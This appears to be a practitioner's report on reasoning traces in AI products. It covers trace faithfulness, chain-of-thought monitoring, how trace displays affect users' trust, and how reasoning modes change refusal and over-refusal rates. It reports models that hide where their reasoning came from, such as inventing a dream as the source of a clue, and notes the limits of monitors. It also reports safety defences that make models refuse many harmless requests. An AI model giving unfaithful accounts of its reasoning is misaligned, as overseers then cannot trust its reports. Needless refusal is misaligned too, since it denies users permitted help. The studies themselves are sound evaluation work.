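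METR also relaxed the standard so that a trace passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 came from a dream, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace fails the strict standard because the model made up the dream, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't solve without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three traces that plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

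The result depends on that relaxed standard. When METR counted a trace as faithful only if it mentioned the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on difficult clues. Hard tasks seem to make models write out their working, but not give an honest account of where it came from.

METR then tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It still caught about 99% when the clue was trivial, often because the trace didn't look like a real attempt at the problem.

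That false alarm rate would be a problem if clue use were rare. If ten of 1,000 runs used a clue, the detector would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 38 runs that hadn't used one, so only one alarm in five would be real. The experiment may also have made detection easier than in practice. The models couldn't solve the problems in the runs with clues but could solve those in the runs without them. METR also had to push the models to use the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time by default.

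Gema and colleagues got a much weaker result with user preferences. Their best monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the trace to what the monitor could already see raised the score by at most 0.02, and there was no detectable gain when the preference came through a tool. This fits METR's argument, which excludes simple behavior such as telling users what they want to hear. The reassuring result therefore doesn't cover some of the influences an ordinary business would most want to find.

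Models also need a trace for fewer and fewer tasks. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can do far more without a trace than earlier models could. The three models in METR's study date from 2025, so its threshold for a hard task no longer applies to the best current systems.

A buyer can roughly gauge whether a task needs the trace by turning reasoning off, asking for the answer alone, and seeing how much accuracy falls. In Sun and colleagues' tests, reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on AIME problems, which suggests that most of its successes there depended on steps it wrote down. A small gain is harder to interpret. On one set of logic questions, the trace raised the accuracy of Lanham and colleagues' model by only a point, yet the model's answers to those questions depended more on the trace than its answers to almost any other set did.

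Even when a trace includes all the relevant steps, its reader must be able to judge them. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three OpenAI models security analyses of computer code to grade, along with the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. The jury's grades for one model's analyses matched a human expert's 42% of the time, while marking every analysis correct would have matched the expert's grades 53% of the time. In one case, all three models accepted a claim about a memory error that could not occur.

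### What a mention or an omission tells the reader

A trace that names a factor as a reason is good evidence that the model noticed it, but weaker evidence that the factor changed the answer. The model may have already reached its conclusion and cited the factor only as a final check.

The absence of a mention is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how often the model's traces mention such factors when they do affect the answer. Suppose a customer's stated opinion changes 20% of a model's answers, and the trace mentions the opinion in a quarter of those cases and never otherwise. When a trace doesn't mention the opinion, there is still a 16% chance that it changed the answer. If traces mention it in 90% of the cases where it matters, that chance falls to about 2%. The mention rate has to come from a test that resembles the real situation and introduces the factor in the same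 way, since the same model's traces may mention an influence from the user's message but omit one from a retrieved document.

A hint's absence from the final answer is even weaker evidence that the model didn't use it. In Young's study, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Trace length doesn't reliably indicate faithfulness either. Anthropic's unfaithful traces were longer than its faithful ones, and Young found no consistent relationship across models.

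When it matters whether a factor drove an answer, the better test is to change only that factor. A company that uses a model to screen job applications can run the same application 20 times with one name and 20 times with another. If the model recommends an interview 16 times for the first name and 6 times for the second, the name almost certainly matters, whatever the traces contain. The same test works for products that hide the trace and for refusals, which a model may settle on before it writes any reasoning. At the $0.096 per call in the earlier example, the 40 runs cost $3.84.

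## Deciding whether to show the trace to users

A product can show the raw trace, a summary, the answer alone, or an explanation that a model writes separately after the answer. The case for showing more than the answer rests largely on the claim that it helps people judge the answer, which several groups of researchers have tested.

### From raw traces to summaries

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it gave three reasons for showing the raw trace. Users could understand and check answers more easily. Researchers could look for contradictions between the trace and the answer, as Anthropic had already done to identify possible deception. And traces are often interesting to read.

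Anthropic also listed drawbacks. It hadn't applied its usual character training to the trace, so the trace sounded more detached than Claude's answers, and it contained wrong and half-formed ideas. The trace might also be unfaithful, and attackers could use it to find ways around the model's safeguards. More speculatively, a model that learned during training that people would read its traces might start to hide things from them. Anthropic called the display a research preview and said it would reconsider the decision for later models.

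With Claude 4, Anthropic switched to returning summaries of the trace. In October 2025, Anthropic told developers in its *extended thinking* documentation to contact the sales team if they needed the full trace of a Claude 4 model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned the full trace at that time. By November 2026, no display setting returned the raw trace. Anthropic says it summarises the trace to prevent misuse.

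Only some of the original reasons require showing the trace to users. A company can search traces for signs of deception without displaying them, although outside researchers then can't search them. Helping users check answers requires showing them something, but a summary might be enough.

### What the companies show now

Anthropic's newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return a summary of their reasoning only if the developer asks for one. A beta setting hides the reasoning but returns the short progress notes that some models write between tool calls. This may suit an agent whose users mainly want to know that it is still working.

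A team might try to get around the restriction by telling Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer. On several recent models, including those two, Anthropic may refuse such a request and label it "reasoning extraction". Teams whose prompts include an instruction like "show all your reasoning" should test for this before launch.

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for o3 and o4-mini, says users see only summaries for safety reasons. The gpt-oss models are an exception because anyone can run them. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to companies hosting them how to return the raw trace, and says OpenAI's own hosted models won't offer it "for the time being".

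OpenAI's summaries can also be missing, so the interface needs to work without them. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, JD42 reported that the "concise" setting had stopped returning any text. In another thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf said missing o3 summaries were expected for some requests, particularly those that include tools.

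*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that show what appears to be a summary of the trace. DeepSeek has been more open. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) chose DeepSeek-R1 for *ReTrace* because it was one of the few models that revealed its complete trace.

### Whether a trace helps people spot wrong answers

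Palod and colleagues tested five displays on high school graduates, with 25 people per display. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. They judged whether each answer was correct and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

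One group saw only the answer, another also saw the raw trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The other two groups saw explanations that DeepSeek-V3 wrote from the question and answer alone. One group's explanations argued that the answer was right, and the other's gave arguments for and against it.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
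|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The last column comes from the paper's statistical appendix, whose figures match the acceptance rates. The main text gives slightly different figures for some displays, including 53.8% for the answer alone and 56.2% for the summary.

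Showing people the raw trace raised their acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, because people who saw the trace accepted more answers overall and still accepted over half of the wrong ones. But people who saw only the answer accepted about as many wrong ones. The conclusion better fits the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, although it raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14.

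The paper's own measure of misplaced trust also contradicts the claim. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lower with the trace (41.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%). Palod and colleagues describe arguments for and against as the only display that improved on the answer alone for both right and wrong answers, but the summary also did so, by a smaller amount.

These results don't show that traces are harmless, because each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgments. If those judgments are independent, the trace could have lowered or raised acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 14 points, and its effect on right answers could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. The difference between the two effects could also be due to chance.

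The evidence for arguing both sides is also suggestive. Correct judgments were 7 points more common than with the answer alone, but the 95% interval runs from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. A regression that allowed for differences between participants and problems did find the advantage statistically significant (p = 0.03).

### Who benefited, and from what

On problems participants said they couldn't solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with the answer alone, 58.9% with the trace, 57.0% with the summary and 56.7% with arguments for both sides. Palod and colleagues favor arguing both sides for these users, but the trace did slightly better in this group. Of the answers people accepted, 43.9% were wrong with the trace, compared with 45.9% with both sides.

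When participants said they knew the answer immediately, however, they judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation and 63.6% with the trace. The study recruited people who weren't expected to be able to solve the problems, so this group was probably small, and a few judgments could account for the gap. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that showing the trace in a product for specialists will help them.

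The results by perceived helpfulness support the paper's claim more strongly. After each judgment, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages imply that participants accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they found the trace helpful, and about 53% and 22% when they didn't.

A convincing trace may therefore stop people from noticing mistakes. But people judged the answer before they were asked whether the trace was helpful, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong. Palod and colleagues also don't report results for individual problems, so it's impossible to tell whether one or two of the four problems shown to everyone largely determined the averages.

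Helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to which display worked best. Participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful in 83.0% of responses and the raw trace in 56.5%, yet they accepted the most wrong answers when shown the one-sided argument. A team that chose its display by asking users what they liked could easily choose the one-sided argument.

Arguing both sides has a weakness too, since it can cast doubt on a correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed possible errors, such as getting a sign wrong, without identifying an actual one. Doubts like these may be why people accepted fewer correct answers when they saw both sides argued than when they saw the trace.

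The extra explanation costs little. In the study, each side had a limit of 250 words, so both sides together are up to roughly 700 tokens. That costs about one cent at the earlier illustrative price of $15 per million output tokens. Generating the text takes about nine seconds at 80 tokens a second.

### The format people prefer

A team that shows some reasoning also has to choose a format for it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 answered arithmetic, logic and factual research problems in each format. The researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six, then inserted a single error into some of the explanations. Participants had to identify the wrong step, if there was one.

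| Format | Preferred by | False alarms | Found the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Steps chosen by a vote among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

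A false alarm is a report of an error in a correct explanation. Plain step-by-step text had the fewest false alarms and the highest share of errors found. The three structured formats at the bottom of the table together received 62% of the preference votes, but people raised more false alarms with each of them than with plain text.

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, beat plain text by only 13 votes to 11. The false alarm rates also come from few judgments, because each participant saw each format only once in this part of the study, sometimes with an error and sometimes without. The rates for plain text and for the series of smaller problems are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 explanations and 5 in 24, a difference that could easily be chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap in finding errors, which was 95.5% for plain text against 57.1% for the plan.

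People located 90.5% of the errors in the format that used a series of smaller problems, so structure doesn't always make errors harder to find. For the factual questions, Lim and colleagues could insert clean errors into only two of the six formats. The formats therefore weren't tested on exactly the same material, and part of the difference between them may come from the tasks.

These explanations had fewer than four steps on average, so the good result for plain text doesn't extend to a raw trace, which can be thousands of words long. In an example from Felder and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 works out that a girl needs $5 more for a wallet, then recalculates the total, rereads the question and sets up an equation, getting $5 each time.

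Felder and colleagues built two interactive displays that divide a DeepSeek-R1 trace into labelled phases, each with a summary that opens to show the original text. In an 18-person study, participants understood the model's approach more accurately and with less effort using these displays than when reading the raw text. But people who understand the approach may still miss mistakes in it. For most products, a few plain steps that users can expand are a reasonable starting point, provided the team tests whether people can still find errors in them.

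### Missing steps and a confident tone

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied which errors people notice. They showed each of 800 participants one AI judgment about a moral situation, with a picture and an explanation. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

Participants reported an error in 69.0% of explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who saw a sound explanation (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale), while people who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99.

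The weak result for missing steps is a concern for summaries, which leave out steps by design. Park and colleagues didn't test summaries, and some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state. But a reader who doesn't notice a gap in a full explanation is unlikely to notice one that a summariser introduces.

Using a second model to check explanations is only a partial safeguard. Park and colleagues asked six models to check the same explanations, and the models caught 30 to 68% of the missing steps. In a further test, asking a checker specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but the checker also flagged half of the sound explanations.

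Wording also affected how many participants reported an error, but it hardly changed their trust. Park and colleagues rewrote the explanations with hedges such as "might" and "possibly", or with confident phrases such as "without doubt". An error was reported by 50.4% of participants with hedged wording, 47.0% with the original wording and 40.5% with confident wording.

These three figures seem to include the sound explanations, because the detection rates for the flawed ones alone average about 58%. So some of the drop with confident wording could come from fewer false alarms. However, the effect was largest for missing steps, where readers already did worst. A team that writes its own summaries or explanations can at least tell the model to keep expressions of doubt, and check that it does.

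### Visible thinking can change trust without changing the advice

In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. One group saw only the advice. The other two first saw a "thinking" statement for five seconds. It expressed either emotional support, such as aiming to validate the user's feelings, or expertise, such as aiming to rely on psychological research. The researchers used the same prompt to generate the advice for all three groups.

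The statements changed how people saw the chatbot. On a 100-point scale, people rated its empathy at an average of 55.6 with the emotional statement and 45.8 with no statement. A score for understanding and trust was 71.6 with the expert statement and 61.7 without one. Ratings of competence and willingness to use the chatbot again didn't differ significantly.

GPT-4o wrote the statements to describe the chatbot's values. They were not reasoning traces, and the prompt for the advice didn't ask the model to rely on them. A message such as "I'm drawing on reliable evidence" can therefore raise trust even if the advice is no more reliable. The group that saw no statement also didn't get the five-second pause. This may have contributed to the difference in trust, since Tan and colleagues found that people rate slower responses as more thoughtful.

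Some participants, however, found the emotional statements patronising or fake, and one was irritated by the wait. Another was disappointed because the statement had led them to expect more empathetic and personal advice. A progress message that describes what the software is doing, such as searching a database, avoids raising expectations that the answer may not meet.

### Testing a display with right and wrong answers

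The studies above used particular tasks and older models, so a product team needs its own test. Most importantly, the test needs to include both right and wrong answers and measure how often people accept each.

1. Collect real questions whose answers someone can verify, and run them through the model at the planned effort setting. Use mistakes the model actually made where possible, because planted errors may be easier to spot.
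2. Select equal numbers of right and wrong answers.
3. Assign each participant at random to one display. One group should see the answer alone.
4. Ask whether they would use each answer, and pay a small bonus for correct decisions.
5. For each display, calculate the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted.

A single average of trust or acceptance would not show the most important difference, which is how much more often users accept right answers than wrong ones. Suppose half the answers are right, and a new display raises acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75% and of wrong answers from 54% to 69%. Users have become more trusting but no better at telling the two apart, and the share of correct judgments is still 53%.

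The test needs more people than most usability studies. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 54% to 44% in the share of wrong answers that users accept, each display needs about 390 judgments of wrong answers. That means nearly 100 people per display if each judges four wrong answers, and somewhat more in practice because one person's judgments tend to be alike. Palod and colleagues had about a quarter as many.

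The best display depends on how often the product is wrong and what each kind of mistake costs. If *w* is the share of the product's answers that are wrong, the average cost of users' mistakes per answer is

*w × wrong answers accepted × cost of accepting one + (1 − w) × right answers rejected × cost of rejecting one*

This example uses Palod and colleagues' acceptance rates and assumes a product that is wrong 10% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer costs $50 and rejecting a right one costs $2, the average cost is $3.15 when users see the trace and $2.93 when they see an explanation that argues both sides. The saving of 22 cents is far more than the extra cent the explanation costs. If both mistakes cost $2, the trace is cheaper, at $0.56 compared with $0.68. At this error rate, arguing both sides is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer costs more than about nine times as much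 as rejecting a right one.

This calculation assumes that people accept answers at the same rates in the product as in the test. They may accept more answers, both right and wrong, once they learn that the product is usually right, so it helps to have another group judge right and wrong answers in the product's real proportions. That group needs to be much larger because it will see few wrong answers. If users can check answers in the product, the test should let participants check them too, and record how often they do. A display that leads people to check the wrong answers but not the right ones may be more useful than one that helps them guess which answers are right.

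## Testing refusals with reasoning switched on and off

A model that refuses more harmful requests with reasoning on may be better at recognising harm, or just more cautious about everything. To find out which, a test has to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. It also has to run both sets through the same model with reasoning on and off, because two different products also differ in their training, including any tool-use tuning.

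### The paired test

1. Collect harmful requests that the product should refuse, and harmless requests that resemble them.
2. Fix the model version, system prompt, tools and output limit, and change only the reasoning mode.
3. Run every request several times in each mode.
4. Sort the final answers into full answers, partial answers, refusals, abstentions and blocks by the provider's own filter.
5. Report the harmful-request refusal rate and the over-refusal rate for each mode, along with the number of requests whose result changed in each direction.

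With 200 requests of each kind and five runs per mode, the test takes 4,000 calls. At the earlier illustrative prices, that costs about $204, nearly all of it for the calls with reasoning on.

The harmless requests need to look suspicious, because models rarely refuse plainly harmless ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, contrast "How do I blow up a house?" with "How do I blow up a balloon?" They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on different styles of refusal. A copy trained on refusals that opened with a stock apology answered 39% of one set of harmless look-alikes, while a copy trained on refusals that gave only the reasons answered 71%. The second copy complied with more harmful requests on one test set (6% against 2%) and the same share on another. The stock apologies apparently taught the model to react to alarming words, even in harmless requests.

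The system prompt has to stay the same when comparing refusals with reasoning on and off, because it can change the rates of both harmful responses and over-refusals. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 with the system prompt from its claude.ai product, harmful responses fell from 3.35% to 0.80%, but over-refusals rose from 0.59% to 1.54%.

Partial answers and filter blocks should each be counted separately. A partial answer is a safety failure if the request was harmful and a failure to help if it was harmless, so counting it as a refusal would make the model's score too high on harmful requests and too low on harmless ones. According to the unofficial guide claudekit, the API marks filter blocks on Claude Fable 5 with a stop reason of "refusal" in an otherwise successful response, so a test script that checks only for errors will miss them. Reasoning can't be switched off on that model,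 so the closest substitute is to compare its lowest and highest effort settings.

### Why one rate is not enough

Suppose that with reasoning off, a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones that look suspicious. These are three possible results with reasoning on.

| Result | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 80% | 10% |
| On: better judgement | 90% | 5% |
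| On: more cautious | 90% | 30% |
| On: more permissive | 60% | 5% |

Testing whether reasoning improves a model's judgement about refusals requires both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses more harmful requests may just be more cautious, and one that refuses fewer harmless requests may just be more permissive.

How many harmless requests a cautious model wrongly refuses depends on the mix of requests it receives. If a product receives 100 harmful requests a month and 2,000 harmless ones that look suspicious, the more cautious model stops 10 more harmful requests and wrongly refuses 400 more harmless ones. That may be a good trade for questions about nerve agents but a very bad one for questions about cold medicine.

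### The case that reasoning helps

A reasoning trace lets the model work out what a request is for, consider what an answer would enable, and check the request against a written policy before deciding whether to answer. In principle this could reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals, since the model might notice when a request is more harmful or more innocent than its wording suggests.

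In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines information from different parts of a long text. They ran gpt-oss-20b at three effort settings on 900 such inputs, each about 16,000 tokens long.

| Effort | Average reasoning length | Safe responses | Failed to recognise the harm |
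|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% |

Most of the improvement came from cases where the model had previously failed to recognise the harm. When the text stated the harmful request plainly, the same model was already safe 99 to 100% of the time, so more reasoning could make almost no difference. The larger gpt-oss-120b also improved with more reasoning effort, from 12% to 63% safe on texts of 64,000 tokens.

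High effort adds roughly 900 reasoning tokens per request, assuming four characters per token. This adds about 1.3 cents at the illustrative output price and 11 seconds at 80 tokens a second. Nearly a quarter of the responses were still unsafe.

The study has two limits for anyone choosing a setting. An automated judge scored each response from 1 to 5 for how fully it met the harmful request, and any response scoring below 5 counted as safe, even an incomplete answer that gave some help. Fu and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal at each effort setting, so some of the gain could come from general caution.

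*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) indirectly supports the importance of intent. Across 19 reasoning models, those whose traces more often recognised the user's intent before turning to a safe response also gave much less risky answers (a rank correlation of −0.95), though better safety training could produce both. On requests about cybersecurity and privacy, however, the models often identified the harmful intent and still gave answers that someone could act on.

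### The case that it does little

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) argue that whether a reasoning model refuses is largely determined before it has written much. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b on 2,500 harmful prompts and either 2,885 or 6,750 harmless ones, depending on the analysis. They chose difficult harmful prompts because the models already scored near the maximum on standard ones.

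Their first result is a prediction from the model's internal activity. For every token, a language model computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Ri and colleagues recorded the list from the model's last layer at the first token of the trace, along with whether the final answer turned out to be a refusal. They compressed each list to 100 numbers, *h*, and fitted a simple formula known as a linear probe:

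*predicted chance of refusal = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))*

Fitting the probe means finding the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate refusals from other answers. They split the data into five parts and predicted each part with a probe fitted to the other four, so that no probe was tested on prompts used to fit it.

The probe gave a higher score to a prompt the model later refused than to one it later answered 84 to 95% of the time, depending on the model. Its yes-or-no predictions were right 76 to 88% of the time, with refusals and answers weighted equally. A probe given only the first word of the trace did little better than chance. The signal appeared near the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

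A successful prediction doesn't prove that the model has already decided. The probe might be detecting the topic of the request or how dangerous it appears, and either would predict refusal even if the model decided later. The prediction is also wrong for at least 12% of prompts, which may include the borderline ones where deliberation matters most.

### Cutting the trace and changing its direction

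Ri and colleagues therefore also cut reasoning traces off at 20, 40, 60 and 80% of their length and had the model write eight final answers from each. They measured disagreement among the answers as *4q(1 − q)*, where *q* is the share that refuse. This score is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The average score was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace, which is about the score when 19 out of 20 answers agree.

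This shows that the later reasoning seldom changes the outcome. The first fifth may still affect it, since 200 words of a 1,000-word trace are enough to consider a simple request. The test compares answers that continue from the same partial trace, so two traces for the same prompt could still lead to opposite results.

In 15 to 34% of traces, the reasoning appears to switch from reasons to refuse to reasons to comply, or the other way round. To measure the effect of each switch, Ri and colleagues generated 100 answers from the point just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71 and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate, and about three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. Samples of this size could miss a shift of less than about 14 percentage points from an even split, but most of these cases were far from an even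 split. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a decision was close just because the trace contains reasons both to refuse and to comply.

The most direct test sampled 32 answers per prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off, then took the majority result in each mode. The majority result was the same in both modes for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. No model improved on both sets. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both.

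"Does little" understates the effect of reasoning in that comparison. If reasoning changes the result for as many as 30% of prompts, it matters a great deal to a product, even if it doesn't improve judgement overall. The result for gpt-oss-20b also suggests that some of that model's gain from higher effort in the long-context test may have been caution. But caution alone can't easily explain the fall in unrecognised harm from 72.7% to 13.0%.

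The two findings can both be true. Ri and colleagues cite research showing that a model's first reasoning tokens often predict its answer to an easy question, but are much less predictive for hard ones. A request that states its purpose may be easy in this sense, while a model has to work out a purpose scattered across a long document. Ri and colleagues also tested four fairly small models, and they leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way.

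### Defences that raise over-refusal

Developers have tried to make models reason more about safety, by inserting reminders into the trace or by further training. Ri and colleagues tested nine such methods. The table shows two of them, giving the share of harmful requests refused, then the share of harmless ones. SafePath places a short safety reminder at the start of the trace, and RAPO trains the model to do more safety analysis for riskier requests.

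| Model | Unmodified | SafePath | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% / 6.0% | 31.8% / 13.5% | 65.3% / 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% / 21.2% | 69.3% / 49.1% | 82.3% / 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% / 38.5% | 68.1% / 71.9% | 44.6% / 53.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.5% / 44.9% | 77.5% / 48.8% | 56.0% / 67.5% |

With the reminder, Phi refused a larger share of the harmless requests than of the harmful ones. RAPO made Phi and gpt-oss-20b worse at handling both kinds of request.

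Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly trade one kind of error for the other. Many of their results fit that conclusion, but RAPO also made Qwen and Olmo better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It widened the gap between Qwen's two rates from 7 points to 30 and Olmo's from 8 to 32. But with RAPO, both models also refused a third to a half of the harmless requests, which is too many for most products.

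Fu and colleagues found a similar drawback in another small reasoning model, where two kinds of safety training raised the over-refusal rate from 1.6% to 36.4% with one and 41.2% with the other. A company that adds a safety reminder to its prompt, or buys a model with extra safety training, should rerun both halves of the test.

### Conflicting results from on-and-off comparisons

Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on 1,128 harmful requests, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) riskier, but made the mid-sized models safer. They attribute the largest model's result to a tendency to help no matter what, in which the model treats a harmful aim as a reasonable premise.

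With reasoning on, the 235-billion-parameter model gave no explicit refusal to 79.6% of the requests, compared with 46.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The study tested no Qwen3 model between those sizes, so the only evidence for the reversal at the top is a single model that may differ from the others in more than size. The software identified refusals by matching stock phrases, so it would miss refusals worded differently. Every request was harmful, so the results don't show whether the safer mid-sized models also refuse more harmless requests.

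In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to four models with reasoning on and off. The number of responses that didn't deliver what the user had asked for was almost the same in both modes.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% | 67.0% | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.0% | 61.5% | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.5% | 85.0% | −0.5 |
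| GPT-5.3 | 87.5% | 88.5% | +1.0 |

A change of 1.5 points is three of the 200 requests. The comparison used only one response per request in each mode, so the true effect could be somewhat larger. If 20 requests changed result between modes, for example, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.5 points either way.

A small overall change can also hide larger changes in individual categories that cancel out. Claude Opus 4.6 declined 90% of election requests with reasoning off and 70% with it on, while its refusal rate for defamation requests rose from 92% to 100%. There were only 10 election requests and 13 defamation requests, so either change could be due to chance. But a company that cares mainly about one kind of harm should test enough requests of that kind instead of relying on the average.

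Li and colleagues counted requests that the provider blocked separately from refusals. The provider's filter blocked six of the 200 requests to Claude Opus 4.6 in each mode, so it didn't affect the comparison.

Neither study included harmless requests. Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B tended to comply more with reasoning on. Across all three studies, reasoning did not consistently raise or lower refusals, even within one family of models. The choice of requests and the definition of a refusal may affect the results as much as the reasoning mode does.

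### What system cards report

In a system card, a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards give both rates, but recent ones don't show the effect of reasoning. Each figure in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is an average of results with and without reasoning. The later card for Claude Opus 5 gives one figure per model, without a breakdown by mode. The table shows results through the API without a system prompt. Its first column of figures includes safe redirections as well as refusals.

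| Model | Card | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | 98.18% | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | 97.98% | 0.36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | 97.46% | 0.35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | 96.65% | 0.59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Opus 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% |

The averages still limit how much the two modes can differ. Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful responses to 2.02% of harmful requests on average. If both modes count equally, their rates can differ by at most 4.04 points, with 0% in one mode and 4.04% in the other. By the same reasoning, the over-refusal rates can differ by at most 0.72 points. These limits apply only to Anthropic's own test requests, which are much easier for its models than Ri and colleagues' prompts were for the models they tested.

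Older system cards reported results separately with reasoning on and off. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* describes slight improvements over Claude Opus 4 in both modes, and overall the share of harmful requests handled safely rose from 97.27% to 98.76%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* reports that 99.78% of harmful requests were handled safely and 0.23% of harmless ones were refused. It adds that extended thinking increased refusals of harmless requests, though the rate was very low to begin with.

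### Rates too close to zero or 100%

Several of these figures are too close to 0% or 100% to distinguish the models, let alone their reasoning modes. On Anthropic's child safety requests, Claude Opus 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 all scored 100%. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 refused 0.01% and 0.03% of harmless requests overall, a difference within the margin of error. Updating a test can also change a score by more than the differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8's score on harmful requests fell by half a point between the two cards, which Anthropic attributes to routine updates to the evaluation.

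A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. If a model makes no mistakes on 200 requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Detecting a difference between over-refusal rates of 0.05% and 0.23% would take nearly 7,000 harmless requests in each mode.

When models score near the limit on a test, making the requests harder usually helps more than adding requests, although models soon do well on the harder ones too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, introduced more difficult tests because scores on the older ones were nearing the limit. By late May, Anthropic had retired its harder single-message tests because recent models scored at or near the limit on both the harmful and the harmless versions. Models still have room to improve in longer conversations. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus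 5 responded appropriately throughout in 69% of cases without a system prompt and 90% with claude.ai's.

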